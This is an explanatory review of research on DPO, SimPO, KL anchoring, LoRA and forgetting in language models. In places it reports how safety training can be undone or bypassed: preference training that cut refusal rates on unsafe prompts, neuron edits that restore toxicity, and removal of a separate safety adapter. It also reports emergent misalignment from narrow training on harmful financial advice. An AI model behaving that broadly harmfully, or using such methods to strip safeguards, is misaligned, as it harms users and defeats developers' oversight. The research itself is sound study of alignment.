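In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". Earlier researchers had attributed it to limited model capacity, long answers or interactions between training examples. Razin and colleagues produced it without any of these. They took three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave them statements to agree or disagree with in one word, and ran DPO on a single prompt at a time. In every run, the probability of the preferred word fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

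A language model scores each token by taking the dot product of the token's vector with the network's internal state. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the state along the difference between their two vectors. Much of what the two words share cancels in that difference, so the move may raise some third word's score more than it raises either of theirs.

In a one-dimensional toy version, "Yes" sits at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, so moving from "Never" towards "No" also moves towards "Yes". Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Never" and 0.05 for "Yes". A shift of 2 along this line changes them to 0.24 for "No", 0.004 for "Never" and 0.76 for "Yes". The DPO loss has fallen, because "No" is now 63 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, but the model now answers "Yes" most of the time.

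For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similar the two answers in a pair are, based on the model's internal states as it reads each one. They sorted a standard preference dataset by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The more similar the two answers were, the more the probability of the preferred answer fell, and in the least similar pairs it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the fall.

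Their safety experiment is the most worrying. They had two chat models each write two answers to a set of unsafe prompts, marked refusals as preferred, and trained the models on these preferences with DPO. For over 70% of prompts both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held out of training. Helpfulness played no part in the training data, so a tradeoff between safety and usefulness does not explain the drop.

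Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of preferred answers, prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers worked better, raising refusal rates above their starting level. Training on refusals and compliant answers collected from other models also avoided the problem. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often works well for general instruction following, where the probability lost by preferred answers may go to others that are just as good. Their experiment shows, however, that the reference model in the loss does not reliably preserve a model's existing good behaviour.

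*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred and rejected answers both become much less likely on test data as well, and it too points to the similarity of the answers in each pair. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps DPO's limit on outputs, adds a limit on how the network's internal states can change, and reports that this prevents the excessive fall in both probabilities.

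### Training without a reference

If the reference does so little, one might drop it. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen published in 2024, does so. Its loss is

−ln σ( (β/|w|) × ln π(w) − (β/|l|) × ln π(l) − γ ),

where |w| and |l| are the lengths of the two answers in tokens. It compares the average log-probability per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage, and requires the preferred answer to lead by a margin γ. Both probabilities can still fall, since only their difference counts.

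SimPO's loss does not refer to the starting model, yet SimPO does not seem to move models further from it than DPO does. In the checkpoints that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, 86.5% of the weights were effectively unchanged after SimPO, compared with 81.4% after DPO in another model of the same size. The two models had different training data, so these figures don't establish that SimPO changes models less. Still, the SimPO result shows that a model's weights can stay close to their starting values without a term in the loss that keeps them there.

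Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six methods, then fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal signals, to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. In two of the three models, the probes were less accurate after DPO than before it. Sinha and colleagues trace the loss to a rotation of internal features that the original and trained models share. SimPO left the internal arrangement largely unchanged.

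On a test of conversation quality scored out of 10, the Llama model rose from 6.33 to 6.45 with DPO and to 6.62 with SimPO, which uses no reference model. ORPO also uses no reference model, but it lowered the score to 2.12, so leaving out the reference model is not always safe. All six methods used LoRA, so the differences might be larger in full training.

### The choice of reference

Developers who keep a reference model usually use the model they start from. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that this choice limits what alignment can achieve. To save computation, developers often align a small model that they have trained to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation. Distillation tends to keep common behaviours and lose rare ones. If a wanted behaviour is lost, the small model hardly ever produces it, so it rarely appears in the training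 data. The KL penalty then discourages the policy from moving towards it.

Their argument about sampling is stronger than their argument about the loss. They say DPO's gradient vanishes for a pair whose preferred answer is very rare under the reference. This cannot happen at the start of training, when the weight on each pair's gradient, σ(−m), is 0.5 for every pair. Suppose the reference gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.0001 and the rejected one 0.1. By the time the policy has made them equally likely, σ(−m) has dropped to 0.33 at a beta of 0.1, but to 0.001 at a beta of 1. So a rare preferred answer is a serious obstacle in the loss when beta is large, but a fairly mild one at commonly used values.

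Cha and Cho first tested the idea on artificial data with eight clusters, one of which was the target. They either aligned a six-cluster model and then distilled it, or aligned a model already distilled to three or four clusters. Aligning first gave higher rewards and more consistent results over 20 runs, with DPO as well as with two reinforcement learning methods. It also gave higher rewards when they repeated the comparison with small SmolLM2 language models, using the single prompt "The" and a reward based on a third model's probabilities.

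In the language-model test, however, the broader reference had 360 million parameters and the distilled one had 135 million. Size and coverage changed together, so the larger model may have been easier to train. The test on artificial data has the same problem, since a model with more clusters is also more flexible. The experiments support aligning before distilling in practice, but they do not separate the reference's effect from that of model size or flexibility.

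### What DPO changed in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to an unwanted ability inside the network. They used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with about 355 million parameters, to write less toxic text, and compared the network before and after.

Each layer of the model contains 4,096 neurons that read from and write to a running internal state. Each neuron has a key vector and a value vector. When the state matches the key, the neuron activates and adds its value vector to the state, scaled by how strongly it activates. Some value vectors make particular kinds of words more likely.

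Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments to recognise toxic text, with 94% accuracy. They then looked for value vectors pointing in the same direction as the probe and found many that promote insults, swear words or sexual terms. Subtracting one of these vectors from the model's final internal state cut its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, which shows that the vectors affect what the model writes.

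The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, GPT-2's own most likely continuation was preferred, and a version steered towards toxicity was rejected. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

DPO hardly changed the weights. Every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. A vector can change by 14% of its length and still meet that threshold, but the average norm difference was also below 0.00001. The toxic value vectors remained and still promoted the same words.

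After DPO, the toxic neurons were active less often. Small changes across many neurons in earlier layers together shifted the internal state consistently away from the toxic neurons' keys. Lee and colleagues describe the model's ability to produce toxic text as bypassed, not removed. To check this, they multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten, so that the neurons responded more strongly to the shifted state. Toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above the original level, while perplexity stayed at 23.3. This is a direct edit by someone who knows which neurons to change, so it is different evidence from reversal by fine-tuning.

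### Toxic neurons explain only part of the effect

Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the 2025 version, they conclude that lower activation of toxic neurons explains a small part of the reduction in toxicity.

Their main method was activation patching. They ran the original model with chosen neurons set to their average activations after DPO, and measured how much of the drop in toxicity this reproduced. If DPO worked mainly by reducing the activation of toxic neurons, patching those neurons alone should have reproduced most of the drop. Patching the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 23.9% of it in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

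The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron pushed the internal state in the toxic direction. DPO reduced this push in 52% to 58% of neurons and increased it in the others. The increases cancelled most of the reductions, leaving a net drop in toxicity. The size of a neuron's shift barely correlated with how toxic the neuron was.

Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that helped reduce toxicity into four groups, according to whether the value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was normally positive or negative. Patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO itself did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and produced about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and about 94% in Gemma. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the groups contain every neuron that moved in the helpful direction,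 over half of the total, and they identified these neurons by looking at the trained model. Patching only these neurons, and not those that moved the wrong way, should reduce toxicity a good deal.

In a second test, which did not use the trained model, Yang and colleagues raised or lowered the activations of 55% of neurons in the original models by 1%, depending on how each neuron related to the toxic direction. This matched or beat DPO at reducing toxicity in all four models, though the output followed real Wikipedia text somewhat less closely. Many tiny, well-directed changes are therefore enough to produce the effect, though DPO may not produce it in quite that way.

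The value vectors before and after training again had cosine similarities of 0.99, but the outputs changed more than this suggests. Llama's log perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 1.94 to 2.69, so its perplexity roughly doubled, from 7.0 to 14.7.

Yang and colleagues infer that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities, and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network might bring them back. Their patching experiments support the claim that DPO's changes are spread widely, but the researchers did not test whether random disturbances restore toxicity. A change spread across the network could instead be harder to undo than one confined to a few neurons.

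### Does the anchor cause the thin masking?

Lee and colleagues hypothesise that the KL term discourages large changes to any single weight, leaving many small changes as the only option. Yang and colleagues call KL regularisation the likely cause of shallow safety, and suggest that this shallowness may be an inherent consequence of preserving language quality. If they are right, alignment is fragile because training is designed to change the model only slightly.

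Neither team isolated the cause. Lee and colleagues report one setting, with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.000001. Yang and colleagues also used a beta of 0.1, but added an explicit KL term and tuned its weight for each model to protect language quality. They report no runs without that term or with a different beta.

In the GPT-2 study, the learning rate and the length of training could by themselves explain the small weight changes. The optimiser, RMSprop, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so one update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. About 6,000 pairs in batches of four make 1,500 updates. A weight would move by around 0.0015 if every update moved it in the same direction, and by around 0.00004 if the directions were random. If a typical weight has a size of 0.02, even the larger change keeps the cosine similarity between the original and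 trained weights above 0.99. Almost any loss, including one with no reference model, would have kept the weights this similar.

RMSprop also reduces the effect of beta. Early in training, beta only scales the gradient of the DPO loss by a constant, which the optimiser divides out. Beta begins to matter once some margins have grown. This argument is weaker for Yang and colleagues, who used ten times the learning rate, trained for longer and had a KL term that actually pulls the policy back.

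Mukherjee and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether the KL penalty keeps weights unchanged, though they used GRPO instead of DPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the penalty, and 69.8% of weights stayed unchanged with it and 68.8% without it. How closely the training data matched the model's own output seemed to matter far more. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged, even though its loss contained a reference model.

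These comparisons are limited because many of them use published models whose training differed in several ways at once, and Mukherjee and colleagues did not examine learning rate. Rounding also hides some changes. In the 16-bit format of these checkpoints, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a much smaller net change does not show up.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) gives a newer explanation that doesn't involve the anchor. DPO's gradient is the difference between the gradients of two answers. If both answers open with the same words, the contributions of those words cancel exactly, so only the parts where the answers differ affect the weights. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, Sasaki and Sato found that over 90% of the gradient entries were near zero under DPO, compared with 4% to 20% under SFT on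 the preferred answers alone.

They also found that a few pairs come to dominate training, because pairs with large margins stop contributing to the gradient. After three passes through the data, the hardest 10% of pairs accounted for 52% of the total gradient in Llama-3-8B and 44% in Mistral-7B.

Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that their theory treats the network as linear around its starting point, which may not hold throughout training, and that it assumes sparse gradients instead of deriving them. The gradients also cancel less when two answers have little in common. A small gradient does not guarantee a small update either, since optimisers such as RMSprop scale up gradients that are consistently small. Even so, their account fits well with the work on likelihood displacement. Similar answers make most of the gradient cancel, which keeps the weight changes small, but they also make it hard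 to predict which answers will gain probability.

On this evidence, regularisation is a possible but unproven cause of the thin masking, and the KL penalty has little visible effect on how many weights change. Of the work cited here, Cha and Cho's comes closest to a sweep over beta, but they measured rewards and coverage, not the inside of the network. A proper test would train one model on the same pairs at several values of beta and with no reference model, stop each run at the same toxicity score, and compare the activations.

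Evidence on larger models is also limited. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO left 95.2% of the weights unchanged in a 70-billion-parameter model, against 81.4% in an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, so DPO may change an even smaller share of the weights in larger models. But the two toxicity studies tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and toxic wording is a simpler target than refusal, which depends on what the user is asking for.

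## LoRA and the limits it sets on weight changes

The KL penalty and the DPO loss both compare the policy's outputs with those of a reference model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead limits the weight update. Developers use it mainly because it takes much less memory than full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. Some researchers expect it to keep the model close to its starting point because it trains so few parameters.

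### How the update works

LoRA freezes an original weight matrix W and adds a trained correction to it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA.

Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank r is 8. Then A is 8 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 8. The layer multiplies its input, a list of 4,096 numbers, by W as before. It also multiplies the input by A, which gives eight numbers, and multiplies those by B, which gives 4,096 corrections. The layer scales the corrections by α/r and adds them to its usual output.

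A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the original when training begins. Training then adjusts only A and B. The constant α scales the correction, and dividing by r keeps the first updates about the same size at every rank.

| Rank | Trained numbers for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.39% |
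| 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% |
| 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |

At rank 8, if A maps two inputs to the same eight numbers, both inputs get the same correction. Every correction is a weighted sum of B's eight columns. The rank doesn't limit the size of the correction, since doubling every number in B doubles the correction and leaves the rank at 8.

The trained matrices A and B form an adapter, which developers can store in a separate file. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, because W never changed. Developers can also merge the adapter by computing W' once and storing only the result. To recover the original model after merging, they need a saved copy of it or of the adapter. Subtracting the adapter leaves small rounding errors.

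If a developer releases an open model with its safety training in a separate adapter, anyone who downloads it can undo that training by leaving the adapter out. Merging the adapter into the model's weights prevents this, but users can still fine-tune the merged model.

### Learning less and forgetting less

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the 2023 model Llama-2-7B. In one set of experiments, they continued the model's pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematical web text. They measured retained ability as the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. The table compares full fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 256, the highest rank they tried.

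| Training text | New skill, LoRA | New skill, full | Retained ability, LoRA | Retained ability, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.224 | 0.263 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Mathematics | 0.203 | 0.293 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

The code scores come from the end of training, and the mathematics scores come from models trained on 16 or 20 billion tokens. LoRA preserved clearly more ability than full fine-tuning after training on code. After training on mathematics, it preserved hardly any more and learned much less. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the mathematical text caused little forgetting because most of it was ordinary English.

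A model that learns less should also forget less, so it is more useful to compare models that have learned a new skill equally well. When Biderman and colleagues trained on programming questions and answers, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the coding test (0.498 against 0.497) and forgot less. On mathematical questions and answers, full fine-tuning offered a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Lower ranks generally learned less and forgot less, so developers can use the rank to balance the two.

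Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods more closely in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, using RoBERTa-base, a small older language model. They trained it on six classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning were equally accurate. LoRA still damaged the model's predictions on pretraining text less, so learning less can't fully explain why LoRA does less damage.

### Intruder dimensions

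Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the two kinds of update using singular value decomposition. This method breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, called singular vectors, and each pair has a strength, called a singular value. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to the strongest existing directions. LoRA often added strong new directions, which they call "intruder dimensions", that resembled none of the existing ones.

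A direction counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity to every original direction is below a chosen threshold. Intruders can exist even when the original directions span the whole space, because a direction spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each of them.

Models with more intruder dimensions forgot more. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on pretraining text was 0.97 in RoBERTa runs at different learning rates and 0.59 in Llama-2-7B. The number of intruders had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task.

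To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder in each weight matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar strength increased forgetting.

This is good evidence that the model could do the new task without the intruders at full strength. It is weaker evidence that the intruders are especially harmful, because shrinking an intruder undoes part of the update, while shrinking an original direction damages the pretrained model. A stricter control would shrink the whole update until the weights had moved back by the same amount.

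LoRA does not always forget less than full fine-tuning. At high learning rates, it produced many intruder dimensions and forgot more. LoRA models also forgot much more with α fixed at 8 than with α set to twice the rank, although they were equally accurate on the new task.

Training in several stages also reversed LoRA's advantage. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter after each task and starting a new one. LoRA models lost their earlier skills faster than fully fine-tuned models, and those with the lowest ranks did worst. Each adapter had a low rank, but the changes accumulated. Multi-stage post-training pipelines could have the same problem if developers merge an adapter after each stage, although results from a small classifier are only a rough guide to how a modern chat model would behave.

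### When LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argued that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on most post-training datasets. The lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. On an instruction dataset and a reasoning dataset, the loss fell about as fast with high-rank LoRA as with full fine-tuning. With low-rank LoRA, it fell at a similar rate at first and then more slowly.

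LoRA matched full fine-tuning only with adapters throughout the network, especially in the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. It also performed less well than full fine-tuning with large batches. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so comparing them at the same rate can be misleading.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the results to capacity. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising a text dataset takes about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 0.7 billion parameters, enough to store roughly 1.4 billion bits.

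These figures fit the results of Biderman and colleagues fairly well. Their 20 billion tokens of code would far exceed such an adapter's capacity, and LoRA fell behind on that dataset. It nearly caught up on their 103 million tokens of mathematical questions and answers, which would fit easily. The estimate is rough, because a model can learn a skill without memorising every token. It also covers only how much LoRA can learn, and the company's supervised experiments did not measure forgetting.

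### Why rank 1 can be enough for reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines Lab also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even at rank 1. It attributes this to how little information reinforcement learning gives the model to store. In one experiment, the model produced 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, and each answer received a single reward based on whether it was correct. If each reward carries at most one bit, the run supplies at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model used in this experiment has about 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to store that much information.

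A right-or-wrong reward carries a full bit only when both results are equally likely. If the model is right 90% of the time, each reward carries about 0.47 bits. If it is never right, the rewards carry no information and the model learns nothing. The true total is therefore below 320,000 bits.

The argument also assumes that training uses a policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded answers more likely, and gives a single reward at the end of each answer. Thinking Machines Lab notes that other reinforcement learning methods might extract more information from each attempt, for example by training the model to predict its observations. Even if the adapter has enough capacity, training may not find good values for its weights.

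Morris and colleagues trained only 13 numbers, and their experiment suggests that the required capacity can be far smaller still. They went through 7,500 school-level problems three times and sampled four answers per problem each time, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits. The 13 numbers took up 208 bits.

Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers raised the model's score to only 83%, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on example answers has to learn their incidental details along with the useful steps, while rewards single out what matters. But the model had not written the answers used in the supervised runs, so the difference may come partly from their source.

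An update of 208 bits cannot contain much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. The minimum size of an update therefore depends heavily on what the pretrained model can already do.

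### Replications and failures

Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results with the company's training library, reports that rank-1 LoRA matched the training reward of full fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model. That run lasted 500 steps, and the guide gives no scores on new problems. *Tina* reports that LoRA-based reinforcement learning made a 1.5-billion-parameter model competitive with other reasoning models built on the same base.

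Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes one study closer to alignment, in which RLHF with LoRA matched or slightly outperformed full fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) got worse results at rank 1 in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the rank-1 version scored no better on average than the untrained model across six mathematics benchmarks. But in *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained the base version of Qwen3 8B on very hard problems and found that rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning, while high ranks failed completely.

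| Accuracy (%) | Untrained | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B reasoning model, six benchmarks | 40.5 | 40.5 | 42.3 | 43.9 | 42.5 | – | – | 44.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, hard mathematics | – | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 77.3 |

Yin and colleagues' results are a real failure to replicate, but they may not be a fair test of capacity. The team used the same learning rate for every method, and when they varied it for LoRA, they tried lower values but not the higher ones that Thinking Machines Lab recommends. The gaps between ranks are also small, and rank 16 scored higher than rank 32.

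The adapters that collapsed in Kazakov and Javat's experiments were the largest, so lack of capacity can't explain the collapse. Thinking Machines Lab had found no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the combination of learning-rate schedule, batch size, number of updates and other settings. They did not tune these settings separately for each rank.

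They also trained Qwen3 8B on logic puzzles, and the model solved 11.8% of them with rank-8 LoRA and 19.1% with full fine-tuning. This comparison used one random seed, and in the mathematics experiments, full fine-tuning results had a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points across seeds. The gap may still be real, so low ranks may not suffice for every kind of reasoning.

Their measurements also show that training may not use all the directions a high rank allows. They calculated an effective rank, which counts each direction in proportion to its share of the update. It was 4.7 for a rank-8 adapter and only 18 for a rank-256 one. Full fine-tuning also had a lower effective rank than some adapters designed to spread their updates more widely. These results can be consistent with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning produces nearly full-rank updates, because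 ordinary rank counts even very weak directions.

### Does a low rank keep the outputs close?

A low LoRA rank may limit KL divergence from the starting model in practice, even though LoRA's formula has no term for it. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, trained three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on school-level mathematics. The divergence grew with the rank and was roughly ten times higher at rank 64 and above than at rank 16 and below, while accuracy hardly changed.

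In a separate comparison on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, LoRA at rank 16 kept the KL divergence about ten times lower than full fine-tuning did. The choice between the two methods affected the divergence more than an explicit KL penalty did. Without that penalty, the reward under full fine-tuning fell to zero, while the reward under LoRA was nearly the same with or without it.

Rottman and colleagues also prove an upper limit on KL divergence that rises with the rank. The proof covers a single-layer classifier and small changes, so they offer it as intuition and not as a guarantee for language models.

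The experiments are preliminary too, with one random seed and only 300 training steps. Rottman and colleagues used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning. That rate may have been too high for full fine-tuning and exaggerated its drift and collapse. Their results suggest that a low rank can limit drift in a short run at an ordinary learning rate. This could help preserve abilities if, as some researchers argue, KL divergence predicts forgetting.

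### Small adapters that change conduct broadly

A rank-1 update can still affect a model's answers to almost any prompt. At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so for an input x the correction is

α × (a · x) × b.

The number a · x measures how strongly the input matches the pattern a, and b is the direction in which the layer's output then moves. If a matches a signal present in nearly every conversation, the adapter pushes nearly every answer in the same direction. In the first section, a rank-1 update that increased every weight by the same small amount made the toy network refuse most harmful requests.

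The clearest examples in real models come from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad conduct in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. In 2025, researchers produced this effect with a rank-1 adapter. They also assembled five datasets that could cause it, of which risky financial advice was the strongest.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) re-examines how robust the phenomenon is. It fine-tunes a 14-billion-parameter chat model in three rounds on paired versions of the financial advice data, keeping the original weights frozen. One set of runs trains a single rank-1 adapter, and another trains rank-32 adapters throughout the network. The single adapter has roughly one trainable number for every million original weights.

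The rank-1 formula suggests how narrow training could have such broad effects. Training on bad financial advice rewards any change that makes the advice worse. The adapter could learn a pattern specific to finance, or a more general one that also appears in other conversations. If the training data contain only financial questions, both patterns can fit them. A low rank does not rule out the general pattern, and may even favour it if one broad change fits the examples more easily than many specific ones. The formula shows that this is possible, but not that it happens inside these models.

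Tests for emergent misalignment therefore have to include prompts outside the subject of the training data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), which uses rank-32 adapters, collects 960 answers from each model to 240 broad prompts and has another language model judge them. It tests behavior in the narrow training areas separately.

The same paper tries to realign the misaligned models. It merges the harmful adapter into the model, then trains a new adapter on good examples. Removing the new adapter would restore the misaligned model, because the frozen weights now include the harmful update.

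LoRA freezes the weights it starts from. It limits the number of directions in which each matrix can change, but not the size of the change or the range of prompts it affects. Low ranks often reduce forgetting and drift, but this depends on the learning rate, the scale α and the number of training stages. To preserve particular behaviour, a developer needs a further constraint, such as a KL penalty on relevant prompts or an adapter designed to preserve safety training.

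## Does staying close preserve what the model could already do?

Low-rank training often causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but rank only indirectly affects how close a model stays to its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues tested closeness more directly by comparing models that had learned the same new task but ended up at different KL divergences from where they began.

### Reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised fine-tuning

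They trained the chat model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in a simulator. For each task, they trained some models with SFT and others with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

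The researchers measured forgetting by testing the language models on six benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, instruction following and coding, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. Learning rate and batch size affect both learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost much more on the old ones, especially in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started from higher scores but had the same trade-off when trained with SFT on chemistry.

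The two methods also used different training answers. DeepSeek R1 wrote the SFT answers for mathematics and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry, so the SFT models had to imitate another model's writing style as well as get the answers right. This comparison alone can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the answers.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then built a test small enough to run hundreds of times per method. They trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothing and to identify whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any digit label with the right parity counted as correct, so any even label was correct for a picture of a 6. They trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

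For each possible predictor of forgetting, the researchers fitted a quadratic curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task (Fisher) | 0.58 |
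| Largest stretch of the weight change (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (L2) | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes (L1) | 0.34 |

Forward and reverse KL predicted forgetting almost equally well, so the reverse KL that RLHF penalises is a reasonable stand-in for forward KL here. Weight changes were poor predictors. Some networks forgot after small changes, and others did not forget after large ones.

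The data include checkpoints from the middle of training runs. KL and forgetting both tend to grow during a run, which could inflate KL's R². Weight changes also grow during training, so their R² could be inflated too, but they predicted forgetting much less well.

In the language models, forward KL had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change from the original, the reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

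### The oracle test

If forgetting depends more on KL divergence than on the training method, SFT should also cause little forgetting when its examples lead to a nearby policy. The digit task is simple enough that Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the nearest policy that is always right, which they call the oracle distribution. They used that policy to label an SFT dataset.

Suppose the network sees an even digit and gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.19 and each odd label 0.01. Any policy that gives only even labels for this digit is perfectly accurate. The nearest such policy gives each even label 0.2, at a reverse KL of 0.05 nats. One of the ordinary SFT datasets labelled every even digit as 0, which puts its target 1.66 nats away. Another split the even digits equally between the labels 0 and 4, for a distance of 0.97 nats.

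SFT on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another check, SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. These results are stronger evidence than the correlations, because the researchers changed the target while keeping the training method the same. They suggest that reinforcement learning protects old abilities through the policy it reaches. But no one can calculate the oracle distribution for long written answers.

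### Why on-policy training stays close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that might matter. It trains on the model's own answers, and it lowers the probability of bad ones. To separate these effects on the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues added two methods. Training only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like full reinforcement learning. SimPO with answers from outside sources, which also lowers the probability of wrong answers, behaved much like SFT. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than lowering the probability of bad ones.

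Rejection sampling helps explain why. Take a policy p, sample answers from it, and throw away every wrong one. Let S be the set of correct answers and p(S) their total probability. Any policy q that is always right gives probability only to answers in S, and for those answers p(y) = p(S) × p(y|S). Therefore

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p(·|S)) − ln p(S).

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the divergence is smallest when q equals p(·|S), the distribution that rejection sampling produces. This is the filtered model described earlier.

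Shenfeld and colleagues prove a related result for reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1. They treat each round of training as removing the wrong answers from the current policy and then fitting the model to what remains. They prove that repeating these two steps leads to the policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model, among all the always-correct policies the model can represent.

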